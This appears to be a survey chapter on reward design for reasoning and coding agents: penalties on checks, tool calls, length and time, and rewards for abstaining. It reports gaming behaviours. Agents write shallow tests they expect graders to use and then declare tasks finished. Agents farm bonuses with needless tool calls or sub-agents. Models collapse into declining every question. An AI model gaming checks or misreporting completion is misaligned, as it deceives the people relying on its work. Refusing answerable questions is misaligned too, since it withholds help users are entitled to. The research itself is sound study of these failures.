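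In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) counted checks throughout the reasoning, including those that could still correct a mistake. They had GPT-5 label the reasoning steps of four models on four sets of mathematics problems. Between 85 and 95 percent of the rechecks only confirmed an earlier result. The models also reflected most often on the easiest set, so difficulty doesn't explain the frequent reflection. In a separate pool of about 10,000 labelled rechecks, built from older competition problems, a higher share, about 30 percent, corrected something.

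A check that confirms the result nine times out of ten can still be worthwhile if the tenth catches an expensive error, as in the refund example. Long and colleagues tested this with a program that interrupted a model whenever it began to recheck something, inserting a sentence that said the result needed no further checking. In a second version, the program first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in the pool and inserted the sentence only if more than 80 percent of them had been unnecessary. The table shows average changes over five sets of problems.

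| Model | Accuracy, all rechecks suppressed | Length | Accuracy, selected rechecks suppressed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | −1.4 points | −11% | +0.5 points | −9% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | −2.5 points | −11% | −0.9 points | −8% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | −1.7 points | −13% | +0.6 points | −9% |

The rare corrections therefore added one to three points of accuracy, and a crude filter kept most of that gain while losing only a little of the saving.

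Both studies cover mathematics without tools. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often agents rerun the same tests on unchanged code, a kind of check that is hard to justify. The study covers 1,200 runs of Claude Code and the open-source Mini-SWE-Agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Depending on the agent and model, these reruns occurred in 50 to 83 percent of tasks but accounted for at most 5.4 percent of the cost. In one task, Claude Code ran the same test eight times and hit the same module error each time.

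Hu and colleagues found three common causes. The agent didn't know how to run the project's tests, it had lost part of the output, or it kept reconsidering a diagnosis without editing anything. Charging for test runs directly addresses only the last of these, while better instructions can address all three. Hu and colleagues added seven general principles to the prompt, such as rerunning tests only after a code change or new evidence. The cost per task fell by 8 to 42 percent in six of eight settings, and the share of solved tasks fell measurably in only one, by 1.5 percentage points.

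The value of writing new tests is harder to judge. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, told two models not to write any but let them run the project's own tests. Kimi K2 Thinking used 49 percent fewer input tokens and solved 304 of 500 issues instead of 317. DeepSeek v3.2 used 33 percent fewer and solved 291 instead of 300. Neither loss is statistically significant, but the data for Kimi are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so the effect on solved issues is less certain than the token saving.

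Search agents appear to waste more. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 runs of two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take many searches and other tool calls. A judge model classed 68 percent of the calls as ones the agents could have deleted or merged without losing any evidence for the answer. Calls that brought no new information, such as rechecks of a confirmed fact, were the most common kind of waste and did the least harm. Exact repeats were rarer but more closely associated with wrong answers, because agents often repeated the same call until they reached their call limit.

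### Limits and linear charges

The simplest charge is a fixed limit:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct and within the limit, otherwise 0

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) describes ThinkPrune, a method that trains a reasoning model under a token limit of this kind. A related method, L1, trains the model to keep to a length the user chooses. Like the budget gate, such a limit gives an agent no reason to stop early, so it can use any remaining tokens to recheck its work. If a task needs more tokens than the limit allows, no attempt earns any reward, and the agent has no reason to work on it carefully.

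A linear penalty charges for every token:

reward = correct − a × tokens

An agent should then run a check only if the check raises the chance of success by more than *a* times its length in tokens. This discourages useless checks of any length, but it also discourages attempts at hard tasks. If *a* is 0.02 per thousand tokens, an attempt of 20,000 tokens incurs a penalty of 0.4. If such attempts succeed 30 percent of the time, their average reward is −0.1, while giving up immediately gives a reward of 0.

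### A price for each tool call

Tokens are a poor measure of a check that sends a short command and then occupies a server for ten minutes. Designers can charge for calls instead:

reward = correct − price × number of calls

*Learning When to Use Tools*, a student project by Srinivasan at Stanford University, shows how an agent's behaviour changes with the size of the usage penalty. The agent was a network of about 6,000 parameters, not a language model. It chose between thinking, using a calculator, looking up a fact and answering. Without tools, it was right on 90 percent of easy tasks, 50 percent of medium ones and 10 percent of hard ones. With the right tools, it was almost always right.

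When the reward counted only the outcome and the number of steps, the agent made 1.32 tool calls per task, including calls on easy tasks that it would usually have got right without them. With a penalty of 0.10 per call, it stopped using tools on easy tasks. At 0.50 it used them only on hard tasks, and at 1.00 it used none, and its accuracy fell to 53.5 percent. It began to drop tools on medium tasks at a penalty of 0.30, even though tools raised success on those tasks by 50 points. This is probably because some tasks needed two tools, which halves the gain per call.

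Srinivasan compared the agents on a score that deducted 0.1 per call, and the agent trained with a penalty of 0.10 per call did best. This agrees with the threshold arithmetic, in which the penalty should equal the actual cost of a call. A per-call penalty also encourages the agent to do more in each call, since a script that runs the whole test suite incurs the same penalty as one that runs a single test.

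Rewarding good tool calls instead of penalizing all calls worked poorly. When Srinivasan added a bonus of 0.1 for each call to a suitable tool, the agent made 8.1 calls per task and received the bonus each time.

Another student project from the same course trained a small controller to decide when a coding model should edit, test or stop. The students expected bonuses for testing to produce disciplined self-checking, but the controller given them ran tests in 31 percent of its actions and ended the task in only 4 percent. The figures were 8 and 19 percent for a controller penalized for using tokens and running tests. By the end of all five training runs, the controller with testing bonuses solved none of the held-out problems, although in four of the runs it had solved 80 to 90 percent early in training. Both projects are toy experiments that help show the mechanism but can't predict how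 often large agents do the same.

### Comparing an attempt with the shortest correct one

A single price is too high for some tasks and too low for others. One way around this is to compare each rollout with the shortest correct rollout in its group. A simple version is:

reward = correct × (1 + 0.5 × (fewest calls + 1) ÷ (calls + 1))

where "fewest calls" is the lowest number in any correct rollout of the group. Suppose four correct attempts used 3, 3, 5 and 5 calls. The shorter ones earn 1.5 and the longer ones 1.33, so training favours the shorter ones.

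In a later group, one attempt happens to answer correctly from memory, and the others use 3, 5 and 5 calls. The attempt from memory now earns 1.5, the one with 3 calls earns 1.125, and the two with 5 calls earn 1.08 each. The group's mean is about 1.2, so training discourages all three attempts that looked something up, even though they were correct. The standard keeps getting stricter as the agent makes fewer calls.

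OTC-PO, a published method for reducing tool calls, also compares the number of calls in each rollout with the fewest in a correct one. Ye and colleagues reimplemented it and used it to train Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. After 300 steps, the largest model had almost stopped using tools, at 0.01 calls per rollout. An agent is unlikely to recover from this, because its rollouts contain almost no calls to reinforce. The two smaller models did not collapse. An earlier snapshot of the largest model had succeeded on 52.1 percent of GAIA questions with 5.6 calls per question, compared with 51.3 percent and 10.7 calls before training. A designer who tracked the number of calls could therefore have stopped training before the collapse.

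### The curved penalty in Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a company charges for effort in a coding agent that it sells. Composer 2 builds on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot with about a trillion parameters, so it is far larger than the models in most of these experiments. Its reward includes a length penalty:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k × (1 − q))

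Here x is a weighted sum of six quantities: thinking tokens, tokens in tool calls, tokens in tool outputs, tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The constants k and q set how sharply the curve flattens. If q is 0, the penalty is linear.

With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the formula becomes 2 × (√(1 + x) − 1). If x counted only tool calls, the fourth call would add 0.47 to the penalty and the hundredth would add 0.10. Cursor says it uses this curve because users notice extra effort more on an easy request than on one that takes hundreds of calls. It wants the agent to answer easy requests quickly and still think for a long time about hard ones.

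The curve fits a user's impatience better than it fits the cost of running the agent. A model reprocesses its earlier tool results on every turn, so the hundredth call usually costs more to run than the fourth, but its penalty is smaller. The agent also has little reason to avoid another test run late in a long task, which is where Hu and colleagues found most of the reruns. It has the strongest reason to skip looking at the code at the start of a task, when the penalty per call is largest.

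Cursor reports that such penalties taught the model efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel. This fits the formula, because parallel calls use fewer turns. However, the claim is based on observing the trained model, not on a measured comparison with a model trained without the penalty.

Cursor also rewards coding style and communication, and penalises poor tool use, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. During training, staff watched for new habits and sometimes added a reward in response. At times the model wrote long chains of reasoning in code comments, or used only the terminal instead of its other tools. A penalty that weighted thinking tokens more heavily than other tokens would encourage the first habit, although Cursor doesn't say what caused it.

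Composer 2's training omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation because Cursor found that this step magnified small differences in behaviour between equally correct rollouts. The size of the length penalty therefore still matters in groups where all the rollouts are equally correct.

### Charging for elapsed time

Elapsed time differs from tokens and calls because work can overlap. Suppose an agent plans for two minutes and then starts three checks at once, which take one, one and six minutes. The total work is ten minutes, but the user waits eight. The wait depends only on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must run one after another.

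The simplest time penalty is λ × T, where T is the length of the critical path. In the example, the two short checks add nothing to T, so an agent could add any number of useless one-minute checks without lowering its reward. A designer who wants to limit spending as well as waiting time therefore needs a second penalty for total work.

A time penalty also has to apply to the steps that caused the delay. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) multiplies each step's penalty by the length of the longest path through that step, divided by T. The planning and the six-minute check receive the full penalty. A one-minute check lies on a three-minute path, so it receives 3/8 of the penalty. *Parason* (2026) penalizes a reasoning model for the number of tokens on its critical path, with correctness as the main objective, and separately rewards useful parallel branches.

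Moonshot rewarded parallel work only temporarily. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the reward for the agent that coordinates others in Kimi K2.5 was:

reward = task performance + λ₁ × speed-up from parallel work + λ₂ × sub-agents that finish

Moonshot lowered the weights on both bonuses to zero during training. The bonuses encourage the model to try parallel work early on, but if they stayed, the model could collect them by starting sub-agents it didn't need. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) leaves time out of the reward. It trains research agents on the outcome and uses the critical path only to measure the result. This avoids having to choose a weight for time, but it also means the agents aren't directly rewarded for being fast.

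### When a charge removes useful work

An agent can reduce its penalty for tokens, tools and time by checking less or by working less. Wu and colleagues measured the two separately. Their table covers the original model; LC-R1, which rewards short answers; DAST, which adapts the length budget to the problem's difficulty; and SPAE, their own method, which gives less credit to steps after the solution.

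| Model | Solving tokens | Checking tokens | Wrong answers that had been right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,354 | 1,511 | 8.1% | 46.0% |
| LC-R1 | 2,828 | 299 | 4.7% | 42.0% |
| DAST | 3,970 | 1,424 | 10.3% | 46.5% |
| SPAE | 3,483 | 614 | 2.7% | 51.1% |

LC-R1 removed four fifths of the checking and a third of the solving, and accuracy fell by 4 points. Its reward apparently didn't separate checking from solving well enough. The comparison with SPAE is rough because Wu and colleagues tested the published LC-R1 and DAST models without retraining them on SPAE's data.

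Tool charges can do the same. On 2Wiki, a set of questions that usually require combining two facts, OTC-PO training cut the 4-billion-parameter model's tool calls from 3.1 to 1.5 per question, and its success rate fell from 66 to 52 percent. Such questions leave little room to cut calls, since an agent that looks up only one of the two facts has to guess the other.

Prompts that ask for fewer tool calls also remove calls the model needs. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), such a prompt reduced a small Qwen3 model's calls on both easy and hard tasks, but accuracy fell about 2.5 times as much per saved call on the hard ones.

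But penalizing tool calls doesn't always lower accuracy. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims against figures, added OTC's efficiency term to its reward. Calls per claim fell from 1.05 to 0.74, while accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on two benchmarks. The test prompt encouraged tool use, so the model trained without the penalty may have called tools that distracted it. In contrast, *AdaTIR* (2026) reports a 14.2 percent drop in exact answers with OTC, and better results with a penalty that depends on the problem's difficulty. That comparison is uneven, because the OTC results allowed three calls per problem and the new method's allowed only one.

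Early stopping can be harder to notice than a falling success rate. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes a pattern from training large coding agents. The agent reasons about which tests the evaluation will probably run, writes a few easy ones, and declares the task finished once they pass. Fu takes an example from DeepMind's work on test-driven programming, in which an agent writes a test that an empty list should produce an empty list, then passes its own test with a function that always returns an empty list.

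Fu attributes this to agents guessing how a grader will score them, not to efficiency charges. But a charge would make it worse. If the grader's tests are as shallow as the agent expects, a quick attempt gets full marks and the smallest charge, so it earns more reward than a careful one. Fu's account is one practitioner's experience and gives no rates. It suggests that before charging for length, designers should score the finished work with tests the agent cannot predict. Fu also found that forcing the agent to continue helped a lot, as did better examples in the training before reinforcement learning.

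### Crediting individual steps

A charge on the whole rollout penalizes useful steps along with useless ones. *CARL* (2025) measured how much individual steps matter by repeatedly returning a search agent to the same points in a task and letting it choose its next action again. The choice had almost no effect on the outcome at more than half of the points and a large effect at about 10 percent. A method that treats all steps alike therefore uses much of its training signal on choices that hardly matter.

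SPAE reduces the credit for a step according to how long the model has already had the answer. It multiplies the rollout's advantage by:

1 − α × (1 − e^(−n))

where n is the number of earlier steps at which the model had already solved the problem. With α = 0.5, the solving steps keep their full credit. The next step gets 68 percent, the one after it 57 percent, and later ones approach 50 percent.

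When a rollout ends in a wrong answer, the same factor also reduces the penalty for checks that overturned a right answer. SPAE therefore adds a second term, which rewards steps that bring the model closer to a confident right answer and penalises steps that take it further away. Removing the first factor increased average length over six tests by 10 percent and left accuracy unchanged, while removing the second term lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Even this targeted penalty can be too strong. Setting α = 1 made answers shorter still but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

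SPAE requires the correct answer during training and has to interrupt the model after every step, so it suits mathematics better than software, where an agent can't write a provisional answer in ten tokens.

Cursor used another method for the next version of its agent. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one bad tool call barely affects the final reward. To correct such a call, the training program inserts a short hint into the context just before it, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the wrong tool. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward its probabilities with the hint, for that turn only.

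Cursor applied this to behaviours ranging from coding style to communication, alongside the usual reward for the whole rollout. The same technique could discourage a redundant test run, with a hint that the tests have already passed on this version of the code. This requires no penalty for each test run, but something has to recognise the redundant run and write the hint. Cursor also says it improved how well the agent matches its effort to the task, but gives no figures on checking.

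### Budgets that depend on the task, and gates

CARE-PO, the method of Ye and colleagues, sets a separate budget for each training task. Before training, a judge model takes a successful run, reduces it to the necessary steps and lists the evidence they produce. The number of steps becomes the budget. Because the budget is fixed, it doesn't tighten as the agent makes fewer calls. The reward is:

reward = value × (1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u)))

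u = calls ÷ budget + share of the evidence missing

The value is 1 for a correct answer, and a wrong answer gets partial credit for the evidence the agent found. The tanh function keeps the adjustment between −1 and 1, and γ sets how steep the function is. An exact repeat of an earlier call counts twice.

With a budget of four calls and γ = 1, a correct answer with all the evidence earns 1.23 after two calls, 1 after four and 0.62 after eight. A correct guess made without any calls has none of the evidence, so u is 1 and the guess earns 1. The agent therefore earns more by finding the evidence in two calls than by guessing correctly. To further protect against collapse, Ye and colleagues add the original successful run to each group, so at least one rollout always contains tool calls.

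Users can ask for low or high effort in the prompt, and training penalizes each call more heavily when the effort is low. The table shows success rates on GAIA, followed by calls per question.

| Model | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5% / 8.3 | 28.1% / 4.1 | 31.9% / 5.0 | 31.9% / 7.6 |
| 9 billion | 40.2% / 8.3 | 40.6% / 5.0 | 39.8% / 3.4 | 43.8% / 4.4 |
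| 27 billion | 51.3% / 10.7 | 52.1% / 5.6 | 57.4% / 5.2 | 54.7% / 6.1 |

For the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort, more than half the saving came from runs that had previously used up all 20 permitted calls, almost always without success. The judge model classified 58 percent of the eliminated calls as repeats, 20 percent as uninformative and 21 percent as necessary. Losing the necessary calls had no visible effect on GAIA results, but it may explain why the same model did worse on the simpler questions in 2Wiki, where its success rate fell from 75.8 percent to 63.2 percent at low effort and 70.4 percent at high effort. A budget fitted to each training task doesn't guarantee good judgment on other kinds of task. DAST's results in the earlier table also show that adapting a budget to difficulty may hardly reduce checking.

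The product in CARE-PO's reward also works as a gate. Ye and colleagues keep the partial credit low enough that a wrong answer always earns less than 0.5, while a correct one earns at least 0.5 however many calls it took. This prevents an agent from earning more by giving up early than by succeeding, which can happen under a linear penalty.

A gate is easier to build than either of the other remedies because it requires only the outcome. SPAE requires the correct answer at every step, and CARE-PO requires a successful run of every training task. However, a gate on correctness alone doesn't protect useful checks. The reward that compared attempts with the shortest correct one was already zero for wrong answers, but it was still higher for the attempt from memory than for the three that had looked something up.

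## What happens when not answering earns a reward

An agent that loses reward for every lookup has an incentive to guess from memory. If "I don't know" also counts as a failure, a wrong guess scores no worse than admitting ignorance. Designers can change this by scoring abstention higher than an error. In training, however, models often don't learn the behavior these scores should produce, and some learn to decline every question. Most of the experiments use factual questions and open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

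### Why scoring only right answers encourages guessing

When a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proves that declining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks it examines score this way, including SWE-bench. A developer who picks models by these scores therefore favours the ones that guess.

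*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 version of the work by Kalai and colleagues, shows that initial training to predict the next word leads a model to make some errors about facts that its training text rarely repeats. Later training could teach the model to admit doubt about such facts, but tests that count only right answers discourage this.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) for a mistake, with 0 for declining. This is Chow's rule with the threshold chosen first and the penalty derived from it. For example, a target of 75 percent means a penalty of 3 (the paper misprints this as 2). They want the target written into the instructions so that a model can adjust to it. If the target is hidden, no single model is best at every threshold, unless it is always right.

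### The three-valued reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar scoring as a training reward, without stating a target in the prompt. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, so an ideal model answers when it is more than 50 percent sure.

The training uses GRPO, which compares each rollout's reward with the others in its group. Suppose a group has two rollouts, one that declines to answer and one that answers wrongly. A reward that gives −1 to both produces no update. The three-valued reward gives 0 for declining, which is more than a wrong answer gets and less than a right one gets, so the declining rollout has an advantage of +1 and the wrong one has −1. If the other rollout is right instead, declining has the negative advantage. The score of 0 can therefore encourage declining on questions the model gets wrong and discourage it on questions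 the model gets right.

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% | 47% |
| Right +1, anything else −1 | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 40% |
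| Right +1, declined 0, wrong −1 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 26% |

The three-valued reward produced half as many wrong answers as the two-valued one, while the share of right answers fell by less than 4 percentage points. The drop was larger on MuSiQue, a set of harder questions that combine several facts, where the share of right answers fell from 26.1 to 15.0 percent and the share of wrong answers fell from 73.7 to 15.9 percent.

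The result also depends on how the training program checks answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced their usual judge, a language model, with a fixed rule, the trained model declined about 96 percent of questions and got none right. A rule that rejects correct answers because of their wording makes answering look riskier than it is. If it rejects half of them, a model that answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time is marked correct only 40 percent of the time, and the reward favours declining.

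### Changing the reward for declining

If declining earns r instead of 0, an ideal model answers when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + r) ÷ 2, so raising r should steadily reduce the share of questions it answers. This roughly matches what Wei and colleagues found. When they trained the Llama model with r at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, it declined 15.4, 24.0 and 33.7 percent of questions, respectively.

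The paper recommends a reward of 0 for declining because it gave the best score for right answers minus wrong ones. That score also counts declining as 0, the same value as the recommended reward. If declining is worth 0.5 to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, with 51.6 points against 49.2 for the model trained with 0.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, tested a wider range of values for r and got a very different result. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of questions that it had to answer from memory. With r at −1, the same as the reward for a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly. Raising r further to −0.75, −0.5 and 0 changed coverage only a little and did not always lower it.

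With r at −0.9, an ideal model declines to answer only when it has less than a 5 percent chance of being right. A small model has almost no chance on many of these questions, so some of the drop in coverage may be correct behaviour. But the next settings should have lowered coverage much more than they did. The table shows coverage in both studies.

| Reward for declining | Ideal threshold | Llama on CRAG, with documents | Qwen on Natural Questions | Qwen on PopQA | Qwen on TriviaQA |
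|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 85% | 52% | 19% | 74% |
| 0 | 50% | 76% | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 66% | 47% | 23% | 73% |

The Qwen model didn't follow the thresholds. At a reward of 0.5, it should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure, so fewer than a quarter of its answers should be wrong, but 38 percent were wrong on Natural Questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated these three settings with two other models, and coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The graded effect on CRAG may come from the retrieved documents or the choice of questions, but neither team tested this.

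Group normalisation can explain the sudden drop. Zhang, Wang and colleagues sampled five rollouts per question. The table shows, for two such groups, the advantage of a single rollout that declines to answer.

| Other four rollouts | Declining earns −1 | Declining earns −0.9 | Declining earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0 | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| One right, three wrong | −0.50 | −0.40 | +0.50 |

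The size of the reward for declining cancels out in the first group, as the deduction for repeated checks did among four correct refunds. The size matters only when the group also contains a right answer.

### Early collapse into declining everything

If most groups contain only wrong and declining rollouts, training pushes the model strongly towards declining. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, early in training, such groups made up most of those that affect how often the model declines. The paper calls the result the abstention trap. Models trained on Natural Questions with the three-valued reward quickly declined more often, and their share of right answers fell. With 64 questions per batch, the model soon declined every question, so every rollout earned 0 and learning stopped.

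Gao and colleagues base the reward on whether any rollout in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers earn 1, and both wrong answers and declining earn −1. If none is, declining earns 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first of two training stages, they use this group-based reward for half the questions. For the other half, right answers earn 1 and everything else earns 0, so groups without a right answer have no effect. In the second stage, they use the group-based reward for every question.

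| Training, on Natural Questions | Llama, 8 billion: right / declined / wrong | Qwen, 7 billion: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% / 6.0% / 55.3% | 23.0% / 32.5% / 44.5% |
| Only right answers earn a reward | 56.3% / 0% / 43.7% | 37.0% / 0% / 63.0% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% / 53.6% / 11.5% | 11.9% / 83.0% / 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 40.6% / 16.7% | 26.3% / 49.5% / 24.2% |

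Both halves of the first stage are necessary. When Gao and colleagues used only the simple reward in that stage, the Llama model stopped declining to answer altogether, and the second stage couldn't restore the behaviour because no rollout contained it. When they used only the new reward from the start, the share of right answers fell to 36.0 percent.

Models trained with KARL give more right answers than models trained with the three-valued reward, but also more wrong ones. The threshold for declining depends on the number of rollouts rather than on how much harm an error does. In a group of eight rollouts where the other seven all attempt an answer, declining earns more than answering only if the model's chance of being right is below about 20 percent. With 16 rollouts, the threshold falls to about 13 percent. A designer who wants a model to be cautious on medical questions can't use this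 reward to set that level of caution.

### Why the KL penalty doesn't stop the collapse

The KL penalty can fail to prevent such drift, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Many designers expect the penalty to prevent it because it discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

They describe the decision to answer with one number, which an S-shaped curve turns into a probability. In the middle of the curve, a small change in the number moves the probability a lot. Near 0 or 1 the curve is almost flat, and the decision is said to saturate. The slope is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1 percent of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000. The collapse then proceeds as follows:

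1. The training questions are hard enough that answering all of them loses reward on average.
2. Updates lower the model's general tendency to answer. Easy and hard questions share this tendency, so the model also answers fewer easy ones.
3. As the probability of answering approaches zero, the reward's effect on the decision shrinks with the slope of the curve. Put simply, rollouts that contain an answer become too rare to teach the model anything.
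4. The pull of the KL penalty is multiplied by the same slope, so it shrinks too.

The average reward rises steadily as the model goes from answering every question to declining them all. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an error loses 4.5, and declining earns 0. If the model is 95 percent reliable on half the questions and 25 percent reliable on the rest, answering everything earns −1.2 on average. The reward would therefore improve from −1.2 to 0 while coverage fell from 100 percent to zero. Answering only the easy half would have earned about 0.36.

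The KL penalty for declining every question is also small. For a model that initially answers 88 percent of questions, the divergence is about 2.1. With the common weight of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.002, compared with the reward gain of 1.2. Che and colleagues show that measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would keep the model answering some questions, but standard training doesn't measure it that way.

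The proof requires that answering everything loses reward on average, that the questions share a limited internal signal of confidence, and that declining is an action the model chooses during training. In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse.

The researchers tested the prediction in three runs on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The training data mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, and each response had to begin with a token marking it as an answer or a refusal. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten updates. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. In a control run that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the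 median stayed at 1.

A single run of a model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten updates. It stayed near zero for about 6,000 updates and then recovered on most of the questions. None of the runs with smaller models recovered within 8,000 updates. Che and colleagues built the training mixes to meet their first condition, so the tests confirm the mechanism but don't measure how often ordinary training meets that condition. They also didn't test refusals in the model's own words.

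The first condition may help explain why TruthRL avoided the collapse. With a penalty of 1, a model that answers everything loses reward only if it is right less than half the time. The Llama model started at 48.8 percent right on CRAG with documents. In KARL's tests on Natural Questions, it started at 38.7 percent, and the same reward made it decline more than half the questions. The Qwen model started at 23.0 percent and declined 83 percent.

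### How group normalisation can cancel the penalty for errors

Che and colleagues also found that GRPO can change the threshold itself. Suppose 15 of the 16 rollouts in a group decline and the other gives a wrong answer, with a penalty of 4.5. The mean reward is about −0.28 and the standard deviation about 1.09, so the wrong answer has an advantage of −3.87. The advantage would be the same with a penalty of 1. A lone right answer has an advantage of +3.87. In general, a lone answer among G rollouts has an advantage of plus or minus √(G − 1), regardless of the size of the reward or penalty.

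Right and wrong answers therefore carry equal weight, as if the penalty for a wrong answer were 1. A penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only when its chance of being right is above 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 82 percent. The update instead favours answering whenever that chance is above 50 percent. Training thus encourages the model to answer a question it would get right 70 percent of the time, even though the designer wanted it to decline.

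This happens only when answers are rare, fewer than about one per group. When they are more common, the penalty's size matters again and pushes the model back towards declining. For questions between the two thresholds, the model should settle at a low rate of answering that depends on the group size. The designer may then find that doubling the number of rollouts per group changes how often the model answers these questions, while raising the penalty from 4.5 to 9 has almost no effect.

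Che and colleagues confirmed the effect by exact calculation and by training a four-parameter decision layer on top of the frozen 1.5-billion-parameter model. The runs that trained whole models used RLOO, which subtracts a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation, so they support the account of the collapse but don't test the change in the penalty.

### Rewards that depend on difficulty

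One group of repairs encourages declining more on hard questions than on easy ones. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the three-valued reward and adjust the advantage of declining rollouts after normalisation. They add

1 − 2 × (right answers ÷ attempted answers)

Each rollout that declines to answer gains 0.5 if one of four attempts is right and loses 0.5 if three of four are right. An earlier version put this adjustment into the reward itself, but that shifted the group's mean and weakened the advantage of right answers on hard questions.

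The adjustment is zero when half the attempts are right, so it leaves the threshold where it is and strengthens the push on either side. It adds its maximum of 1 when every attempt is wrong, the situation Gao and colleagues blame for the abstention trap. If the model declines to answer on every attempt, the adjustment adds nothing and can't restart learning.

Pan and colleagues trained for 20 steps on 656 questions. They tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on a benchmark of questions that a model should sometimes decline. The model did better with the adjusted reward than with the plain three-valued reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and average accuracy was almost the same. Multiplying the adjustment by 0.3 gave worse results than using the full adjustment or none. Each result comes from a single run, so differences this small and irregular may be due to chance.

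In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They first tried adding a fixed reward for declining to answer. With that reward set at 0.05, an ideal agent would decline only when its chance of being right was below 5 percent, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained directly with it declined 99.9 percent of questions.

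The result changed when Zhang, Fan and colleagues started from a better agent. They first trained the model to imitate 5,000 searches by a stronger model, then repeated the reinforcement learning. With rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for declining, it declined 24, 34, 42 and 44 percent of questions, respectively. A reward for declining is therefore especially risky early in training, when the agent can't yet do the task.

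Their own method, AWA-RL, estimates beforehand how often the agent gets each question right without declining. The reward for declining is

1 − pᵞ

where p is that estimate and γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. If p is 0.25, declining earns 0.75 at γ = 1 and 0.5 at γ = 0.5. Lower values encourage the agent to try. The training program also reduces the reward when a batch contains more declined questions than expected, and raises it when there are fewer.

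| Search agent | Right | Declined | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directly, fixed reward of 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | – |
| Trained directly, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 41% |
| After imitation, fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 35% |
| After imitation, AWA-RL with γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 22.5% | 34% |
| After imitation, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 34% |

The method clearly prevents the collapse in direct training, but once the agent has learned by imitation, a fixed reward works almost as well. The method also requires an extra pass over the training questions to estimate p. Those estimates don't change as the agent improves, although the correction for each batch partly compensates.

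### Training a confidence report

Che and colleagues propose training the model without the option to decline. The model always answers and reports its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. After training, software withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold.

The report needs a score that rewards honesty. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a model gets the highest expected score only by reporting its true chance of being right. The best-known example is the Brier score, here in the form

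score = 1 − (outcome − c)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 70 percent of the time, reporting a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average. Reporting 0.5 earns 0.75, and reporting 1 earns 0.70 because wrong answers then score 0.

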